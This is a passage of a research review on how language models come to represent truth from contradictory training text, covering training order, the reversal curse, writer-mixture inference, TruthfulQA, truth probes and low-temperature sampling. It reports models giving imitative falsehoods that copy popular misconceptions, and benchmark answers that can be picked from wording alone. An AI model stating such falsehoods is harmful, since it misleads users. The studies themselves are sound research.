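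The model can be trained to use this information. In a version with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to report which group an alias came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the aliases they had held back. They don't know whether models ever use this information without such training.

If developers trained a model on documents in the order people wrote them, the order could help the model to tell outdated statements from current ones. For example, it might read that Argentina are the football world champions and later that Spain are. In a shuffled corpus, though, the model may well read a page from 2023 after one from 2026, and a copy of an old page can repeat an outdated claim after the current one. A date written in the text is a better guide.

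The signal is also much weaker for individual statements than for the people they describe. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time. This is the more relevant test, because an outdated statement and its replacement usually concern the same person or thing. Training on mixed data removed the signal entirely. The researchers did not train on contradictory statements, which they leave to future work. If developers did train in chronological order, ordinary forgetting would already favour later statements, including later mistakes.

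### Sudden changes in shuffled training

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found large swings in model behaviour during pretraining, even though the documents were shuffled. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the run, such as 68 − 62. A model answers 33 if it continues the pattern and 6 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

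Another test checks whether a model labels statements by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The prompt gives examples that fit both rules, labeling obvious statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true and "The Renaissance began in Japan" as false. The model then has to label statements on which the rules disagree, such as the surprising fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, or the common misconception that frogs are reptiles. Accuracy on these statements rose and fell between checkpoints in both families instead of improving steadily. A model with a low score may still have stored the facts but picked up the wrong rule from the examples.

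Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- Scores on ten standard datasets stayed stable, so the checkpoints weren't simply noisy on every test.
- The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they didn't come from marking each answer right or wrong.
- One more training step hardly changed the results, even with a very high learning rate, so the model wasn't jumping around from step to step.
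- Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

The single-step test leaves room for slower drift, because the arithmetic score collapsed over 20 billion tokens, which is a great many steps.

The researchers conjecture that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow habits learned early in training, and that the text in each window of training determines which prevail. But the documents were shuffled, so two windows of 20 billion tokens are random samples of the same corpus and should be almost identical in composition. The conjecture therefore requires a model so finely balanced that small chance differences between windows can change the outcome.

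A small experiment by Wen and colleagues gives the conjecture some support. They continued training one checkpoint on text that had favoured pattern-following in the original run, on text that had favoured real arithmetic, or on a random sample. The random sample produced more swings, while each selected set kept the model to the expected behaviour. They tried this only on the arithmetic test, so nobody knows which text, if any, would keep a model favouring what is true over what sounds true.

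The swings can also affect performance after post-training. The researchers picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, and trained both on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. But scores on different tests often swung at different times, so a checkpoint that does well on one test may do badly on another.

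### Saving selected text for last

Developers also use order deliberately. Many now end pretraining with a stage called midtraining or annealing, in which they give selected text a larger share. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this as a coarse curriculum, which orders whole kinds of data rather than individual examples. For example, the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained first on four passes through 570 billion tokens of filtered text, then on a pool of 1.26 trillion tokens, mostly instruction-style examples, synthetic reasoning, code, synthetic web text and mathematics.

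Order seems to help beyond the effect of choosing better data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained one model on text in order of difficulty, then trained a new model on a shuffled copy of the text the first had read by its best checkpoint. The second model beat one trained on a random sample of the corpus but did worse than the first.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, offer a theory of why late placement can work. In a simplified model of training, the error above the minimum at time $t$ is roughly

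$$t^{-s}+\eta\int_0^t K(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau .$$

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, which shrinks with training at a rate set by $s$. The integral adds up the noise the model has absorbed, where $\sigma^2(\tau)$ is the amount of noise in the data at time $\tau$, $b(\tau)$ is the batch size, and $K$ shrinks as more time passes after $\tau$. The effect of early noise has mostly faded by the end of training, so with a constant batch size the cleanest data should come last.

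Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the best data arrive when the model is learning least from each token. Zhu and colleagues address this by making the batches smaller when the good data begin, which allows more steps, and enlarging them again at the end. This raised the average score of a 15-billion-parameter model by 1.70 and 2.98 points over two standard schedules. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes another solution, which is to sort text by rising quality, hold the learning rate constant in a final stretch and average six checkpoints from that stretch.

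The best data sometimes belongs before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring a finished model's loss on each batch of its training text and plotting it against when the model read that batch. The loss is lowest on the text the model retained best. If the learning rate drops in steps, this low point can come well before the end of training, and the paper recommends putting the best data there.

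A favourable place in the training order gives a source more influence than its share of the corpus would suggest. This favours true answers if the source is a reliable textbook, but it also favours well-written errors that pass the quality filter. The theory of Zhu and colleagues doesn't cover this problem, because it treats low quality as random noise that averages to zero. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake repeated across many pages, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

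### The reversal curse

Word order within a statement matters because most language models predict text from left to right. The sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" trains a model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. If no document puts the title first, the training loss doesn't penalise a wrong answer to "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?"

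Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a fact in one order may almost never recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that each linked a name to a description, using 30 wordings per fact, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts containing the name. When the name came first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Using larger models, adding paraphrases and including other facts in both orders didn't help, though models could reverse a statement when it was in their prompt.

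The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother), but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it to avoid identifying private individuals.

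*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always produce an equivalent one. For example, "Sydney is a city in Australia" doesn't make Sydney the only answer to "Which city is in Australia?" The reversal curse concerns cases where the reversed sentence does follow from the original.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step changes what the model stores about the name so that the name leads to the description, but nothing in the loss makes the step change what the model stores about the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training in one direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at exactly zero.

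Remedies for the reversal curse add the direction missing from training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Another remedy is to train a model to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model of this kind, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions in one test, while Llama answered none correctly.

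*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates why training models to fill in blanks helps them with reversed facts. A model trained only to predict the next word scored near 0% on reversed facts, while a model trained to fill in blanks scored between 60.2% and 100% on three sets of facts. Its score fell to 0% on all three if the researchers never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive relation between them. The training seems to have taught the models two separate facts instead of one they can use in both directions.

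If a model learns logically equivalent statements separately, counting the documents that support a claim can mislead us about what the model will say. Suppose ten pages say "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and three say "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A user might prompt the model with "The capital of Australia is", and the only pages with that wording continue with "Sydney".

### The reversal curse in recent models

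Large corpora state many well-known facts in both orders, so the problem is less visible. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

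In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. The multiple-choice results don't establish this, because a model can answer a reversed question using only the forward direction. One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a question about the club lists Oasis among the options, a model can check each band in turn and choose the one it associates with the Boardwalk. A model that reasons before answering could think of candidate bands itself and check them the same way. GPT-5's results are therefore compatible with separate storage of the two directions, even though reasoning removes most of the practical difference for facts as prominent as these.

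## Imitating the people who wrote the text

When a corpus contains two answers to the same question, the rest of the page can help a model predict which one will appear. If writers who name Sydney as Australia's capital tend to be careless about other things too, an earlier mistake on a page makes "Sydney" more likely further down. A model can learn this pattern even though nothing in the corpus labels its writers as careful or careless.

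### A corpus as a mixture of writers

Suppose each document comes from a single writer $w$. The probability of a text is then a sum over everyone who might have written it:

$$p(\text{text})=\sum_w p(w)\,p(\text{text}\mid w).$$

Given the beginning of a document, the context $c$, a continuation $x$ then has the probability

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,p(x\mid c,w),\qquad p(w\mid c)\propto p(w)\,p(c\mid w).$$

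The expression on the right is Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to writers who were likely to produce the context and less to the others. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must match $p(x\mid c)$, so its output changes with the context as if it were inferring who is writing.

For example, suppose 90% of writers are reliable and 2% of their claims are false, while the other 10% are unreliable and 60% of their claims are false. The chance that a writer's first claim is false is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.8%. Unreliable writers account for 6 of those 7.8 percentage points, so after one false claim the chance that the writer is unreliable is 6/7.8, or 77%. The chance that the writer's next claim is false rises to 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.02, or 47%.

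| Claims read so far | Chance the writer is unreliable | Chance the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 8% |
| one true | 4% | 5% |
| one false | 77% | 47% |
| one false, one true | 58% | 35% |
| two false | 99% | 59% |

This inference lowers the loss. A predictor that ignores the context has an average loss of 0.27 nats when predicting whether the next claim is false. One that uses a single earlier claim has a loss of 0.22 nats, and one given the kind of writer would have a loss of 0.16.

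The calculation doesn't depend on what "false" means. The figures would be the same if the two groups were equally accurate but one wrote 60% of its sentences in capital letters and the other 2%. A model trained on the mixture can predict the text better by tracking whatever distinguishes the writers, whether that is truthfulness or something else.

### Models of agents

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this on an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believed a set of statements A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each type wrote roughly a third of the 10,000 articles. Each article listed ten statements and did not name its author.

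Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text. Of the articles it generated, 31% contained only statements that the first type of author (A) would believe and 33% only statements that the second (B) would, while the remainder mixed the two sets. A linear classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The network had learned to keep individual articles consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent.

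Real writers also differ in what they want. In Andreas's fuller account, a person's beliefs and desires produce an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text, which is all the corpus contains. A novelist or an advertiser may know the truth and write something else, so it is better to think of a "writer" in the mixture as a person writing for a particular purpose.

Andreas's evidence from real text includes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas acknowledges that such experiments reveal only a small part of what a writer believes or wants.

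If this account is right, asking what a model believes may be a mistake. Andreas argues that a model trained on text by people who disagree has no reason, as a whole, to hold any belief, and that only the writers it models in a given context have beliefs. On this view, a model can represent both a gazetteer that lists Canberra as Australia's capital and a forum post that names Sydney, without representing either answer as its own.

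### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

A model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often models give such imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, superstition or story. For example, when asked what rules all artificial intelligences follow, GPT-3 gave Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

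Lin and colleagues developed the TruthfulQA questions by testing them on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Human judges marked an answer as true if it avoided stating anything false, so "no comment" counted as true. They separately marked whether it was informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions.

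GPT-3 did much worse, and its larger versions gave fewer true answers than its smaller ones:

| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
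| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

Lin and colleagues expected this "inverse scaling". Larger models predict their training text better, which should reduce errors such as wrong multiplications but increase imitative falsehoods. When the researchers asked what would happen to someone struck by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building, the smallest model answered that the penny would fall to the ground, while the largest answered that the person would be killed.

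However, the last column of the table shows that the share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. In this test, larger models mainly gave false answers where smaller ones gave evasive or irrelevant ones. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which scored the probabilities they gave to fixed true and false answers, so the smaller models' evasiveness can't be the whole explanation.

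Lin and colleagues had removed questions that the largest model could answer, which exaggerated the effect. On the 380 questions they hadn't filtered, the average truth score still fell with model size, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. The same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a family of models they hadn't used for filtering. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. That makes it unlikely that the form of the questions was confusing the larger models.

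The "helpful" prompt presents the answers as the work of a careful Professor Smith, and the "harmful" one contains conspiracy theories, but neither gives any information about the test questions. Andreas takes the difference in scores as evidence that a model can distinguish true answers from false ones and give the true ones when the context suggests a writer who wants to inform. The table supports only part of this. Compared with the default prompt, the helpful one raised the share of true answers by 38 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 3. The model mostly imitated Professor Smith's caution, giving more answers that were true but uninformative.

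### What happened to inverse scaling

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which showed scores on the multiple-choice version rising again at the largest sizes. Scores for a model from Anthropic also rose, but only after it was trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt asking for honest and helpful answers. Without that training, its larger versions still did worse than its smaller ones.

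In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that performance on six of eleven tasks fell as models got larger and then recovered. They cite TruthfulQA, which was not one of the eleven, as an earlier example of this pattern. They suggest, without testing this, that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts models from the real one. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it.

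The distracting-task explanation fits well with the idea that a model learns from a mixture of writers. For TruthfulQA, the distracting task would be to recall what people usually say about broken mirrors, and the harder one would be to work out what the writer of this particular page would say. The default prompt is a list of ordinary trivia questions with answers, and superstitions are rare in such lists. Since this context points to a well-informed writer, a good enough predictor should imitate that writer rather than the public at large, and so give true answers even if most answers on the internet are false.

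*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that larger base models also seem to do better than smaller ones. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training makes models more inclined to answer truthfully. The follow-up's comparison of base models of different sizes is less certain when the models write their own answers without worked examples. The paper also notes that developers may use TruthfulQA as a target in post-training, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoids other popular misconceptions.

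In the multiple-choice versions, the options alone can also give away the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory choose the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form. In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* reported that a classifier using six features of the wording, such as length and hedging, still identified the true answers in this version with 68.9% accuracy without the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

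### Truthful personas

No writer is right about everything, so modelling individual writers isn't enough to give a model a general notion of truth. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers into "personas" based on shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If a writer's text on one topic fits the truthful persona, the model can predict that the writer will be right about another.

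Their evidence from real models comes from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA and trained linear probes on its activations to predict whether its answer would be true. The best probe reached a weighted F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65% from the question alone, before the model had written anything. The researchers therefore think the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

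They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as true before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers lowered that share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not raise the share, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so a model trained on the true answers could pick up their style of contradicting the question without learning anything about truth. They therefore also tested the models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection. Human judges rated 54% of Alpaca's answers to these questions as true before training and 59% after training on true answers, a difference well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false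 answers lowered the figure to 31%. The experiment therefore gives little sign that training on true answers made the model more truthful outside TruthfulQA, though it clearly shows that training on false answers made it less truthful there.

To test whether personas matter, the researchers built arithmetic corpora in which they controlled how often each writer was right. Each line names a writer and gives an equation with an invented operator. Each operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. In one corpus, two writers used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each writer was right about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

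Probes predicted more accurately whether the model's answer would be true when the training corpus included a truthful group of writers, even for operators the probes hadn't been trained on. In a related experiment, the training text included some writers who used only three of the four operators. When the corpus had a truthful group, the model predicted that a writer who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth. Without that group, it could predict that the most truthful writer would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar writer was wrong about it.

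The model also encoded both the true and the false answer to each equation. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation far less often. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computed both answers and output the one that suited the writer. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it outputs, without teaching it new facts.

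The arithmetic experiment shows that a model can learn which writers belong together, but not that it learned which group was right. In the corpus with two writers on each side, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the data essentially unchanged. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for real models. They showed that some features identify truthful writers but don't know what those features are. The features could be spurious, such as a formal style that just happens to accompany truth in this text.

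### A hidden bit for truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), leaves out style and assumes only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones.

The researchers looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, whereas false claims in the example with reliable and unreliable writers would coincide six times as often as chance predicts.

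However, "certain-false" means that the article presents an event as not having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is certain-false even if the sentence is true. The news data therefore show that denials cluster, which is weaker evidence than it first appears for the assumption that false claims cluster. A corpus of fact-checked claims, grouped by document, would test that assumption directly.

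The researchers build this assumption into the toy corpus. Each example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the researchers draw both at random from the set of attributes $\mathcal A$. A hidden bit $T$ records which kind of example it is.

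A short calculation gives the benefit of inferring $T$ before predicting $y'$. Suppose the model has memorised the correct attributes and that $|\mathcal A|$, the number of attributes, is very large. If it ignores $T$, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly, for an average loss of

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal A|}=H_2(\rho)+(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal A|,$$

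where $H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the binary entropy. If it knows $T$, its loss is zero on true examples and $\log|\mathcal A|$ on random ones, for an average of $(1-\rho)\log|\mathcal A|$. Knowing the bit therefore saves exactly $H_2(\rho)$. This is 0.69 nats when half the examples are true, but only 0.056 nats when 99% are.

Even the smaller saving was enough for a model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. The researchers trained a one-layer model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even in the random examples, where they were usually wrong. At about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples, it suddenly became possible to separate true examples from false ones with a linear classifier on the model's activations. At about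 the same time, the model became less confident of the memorised attribute when the first pair was false.

A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$. The vectors $e$ represent tokens the model reads, and the vectors $u$ raise the probability of tokens it might write. After training, the layer adds the following to its activations when it reads the first pair:

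$$-\alpha_1e_x+\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y,$$

where all four coefficients are positive. If $y$ is correct, then $g^{-1}(y)=x$ and $g(x)=y$, so the terms largely cancel. If $y$ is wrong, all four remain and the vector is longer. The model then rescales every vector to the same length. After a correct pair there is little else in the vector, so rescaling strengthens the prediction of the second attribute. After a wrong pair, the leftover terms weaken it.

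The circuit therefore compares the attribute on the page with the one the model memorised. The model memorised that attribute because it was the most frequent one for its subject, and the paper also defines the true attribute in the toy corpus as the most frequent one. If most examples had named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same circuit would have treated Canberra as a sign of an unreliable page.

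Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sequence in small models trained on English sentences that they had paired by truth. They also tested Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The correct ending of a sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences about which languages people speak than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones made the correct ending more probable again. These results are consistent with the model inferring that the writer is unreliable, but it might only have inferred that the prompt was a list of wrong answers.

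The two phases were less distinct in checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, where factual recall and the separation of true from false contexts improved together for much of training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 88%, while a probe's AUC for telling true contexts from false ones rose from 0.59 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers found no sign that rescaling created the separation in this model, so larger models may represent truth by some other mechanism.

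### Truth or consensus

A toy corpus of this kind describes no world outside the text. The researchers decide which answer counts as true and make it the most common one, so the experiment cannot distinguish truth from consensus. Probing large models has a related problem. Researchers usually train probes on facts that almost everyone who writes about them agrees on, such as which country a city is in, so a probe that detects agreement will score as well as one that detects truth.

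Separating truth from popularity requires a corpus in which something other than popularity supports the true answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), for example, uses a corpus in which each problem appears once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%.

On one reading of the evidence, models acquire a concept of truth because it helps them predict text. Careful writers differ in style, subject and opinion, but they describe the same world, so truth may be the simplest summary of what their claims have in common. A model may even reach conclusions that none of its sources could, as when a model trained on chess games outplays the people who played them.

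Role-play offers some support for this reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They applied truth probes to statements the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model to speak in character raised these statements' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the statements 14% of the time.

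If the probes measured only what the current speaker would say, these scores should have risen much further. The model seems to have a representation of what is generally accepted that stays the same whichever character it plays. This is hard to reconcile with Andreas's claim that only the writers being modelled have beliefs. The role still had some effect, since the character's own errors scored higher than other falsehoods on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

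Models may instead learn what a certain kind of writer would say. Reference works, textbooks and reputable newspapers make up a large and recognisable part of the corpus, and they agree on most facts. A model that represents "what such sources state" will therefore appear to represent truth wherever those sources are right.

*Social Priors* (2026) gives evidence that what a probe classifies as true depends on the training text. Researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, each on text describing one of four worlds, and tested each version with a truth probe they had fitted to the original model. The probe still separated ordinary true statements from false ones in every version. When the researchers negated the claims about the worlds, the scores for a model's own world fell and those for the other three rose, in all 12 cases they could test. The probe thus scored the claims in each model's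 own training text as true.

This shows that a direction in a model's activations can look like a truth direction in every test with ordinary facts and still follow what the text says when the text changes. It doesn't refute the first reading, because a person who grew up with false books would believe false things and still have a concept of truth.

The probes are also less general than early results suggested. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that capturing both takes at least two dimensions. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which truth signals transferred poorly between datasets, and warns that a probe can learn a task from its own training examples rather than detect what the model represents. A single concept of truth should carry over more easily to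 negated sentences and new subjects.

A model could also have both concepts. In tests by Wen and colleagues, checkpoints of the same model sometimes labelled statements by whether they were true and sometimes by whether they merely sounded true. The evidence so far fits best with a representation of what the training text as a whole treats as established. This representation is more than a style, because Ravfogel and colleagues obtained it without stylistic cues, and more than the opinion of one character, because it largely survives role-play. But none of these experiments shows that it tracks the truth when reputable sources agree on something false. To test that, researchers would have to give false claims the usual marks of a reliable writer and leave the model some other way to work out the facts.

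## When contradictory text favours the true answer

False claims can outnumber true ones and look just as reliable, but they don't have to agree with each other. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer and many wrong ones.

In the earlier example, 60 documents name Sydney and 40 name Canberra. If the 60 wrong answers were instead spread evenly over the six state capitals, each would get 10 mentions and Canberra would be the most common answer. A predictor that draws its answers in proportion to their frequency is right 40% of the time in both cases. Spreading out the wrong answers helps only if something makes the model favour its most probable answer.

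### Temperature

Most language models have a setting that does this, called the sampling temperature. If the model gives answer $x$ the probability $q(x)$, then at temperature $T$ it draws $x$ with probability

$$q_T(x)=\frac{q(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y q(y)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the formula squares them before rescaling, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is known as greedy decoding.

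| Temperature | Chance of "Canberra" if the errors scatter | Chance of "Canberra" if the errors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature therefore favours the writers' most common answer, which makes the model more or less accurate depending on how the other writers' answers are divided.

The table treats each answer as a single token. Real models apply the temperature to one token at a time, so lowering it can fail to favour the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 17, and 40% of writers give it, while the rest split evenly between 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26. A model that writes one digit at a time gives 2 a probability of 0.6 as the first digit. Greedy decoding therefore picks 2 and gets the sum wrong, even though 17 is the most common answer.

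### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the effect of temperature on chess models. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site with about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and the last on players up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game, move by move, and were not given a board, the rules or anyone's rating.

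The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the first model, that is a gain of about 500 points, a gap at which the stronger player normally takes over 90% of the points in a match. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed that limit at any temperature.

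Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish's evaluations, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players usually play sensibly but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

The theory behind the experiment starts with $k$ experts who are equally likely to answer any given question. The best possible predictor reproduces their average, $\bar f$. Write $R(f)$ for the average score of someone who answers according to $f$. Because this score is itself an average over answers,

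$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that samples at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sufficiently low temperatures beat the best expert exactly when the model's single most probable answer does. Whether it does depends on how the experts' errors are distributed. An expert who answers at random a fraction $\rho$ of the time spreads those answers evenly, so the correct answer remains the most probable for any $\rho$ below 1. A model trained on just one such expert can therefore beat that expert. If the experts all make the same mistake more often than they give the right answer, no temperature lets the model beat the best of them.

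Zhang and colleagues think the model limited to 1500 failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. The higher-rated groups' moves did vary less in positions that occurred often enough to compare. This is only weak support, because moves can vary when players choose between several good ones, not just when they make different mistakes. All three models were the same size and none got far past 1500, so that level might also be the limit of a small model that isn't given the board position.

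The idea of a vote also applies less exactly to chess than to the example of Australia's capital. After about 15 moves, most positions appear only once in the data, so each has only one vote, and the model has to treat similar positions as the same question. The researchers also point out that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find ideas no human expert could.

### When most writers are wrong

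Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to facts in a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a network of fictional people, places and other things, and simulated writers who each knew only part of it. They generated the writers' errors by replacing one of the two things a fact connected with a random one of the same type. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writers' paragraphs. With 100 writers who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the writers' 20%.

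Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share their misconceptions, but argue that true answers can still outnumber false ones if people write mostly about what they know. In the selection formula, the writing rate $w$ is then higher for those who are right. If 60 people believe the capital is Sydney and 40 know it is Canberra, but the 40 are twice as likely to write about it, Canberra gets 57% of the mentions. A model can then be more accurate than each of its sources even at a temperature of 1, because the limit above depends on the assumption that all experts are equally likely to answer. For example, a lawyer who writes only about law and a cryptographer who writes only about codes can together teach a model both subjects.

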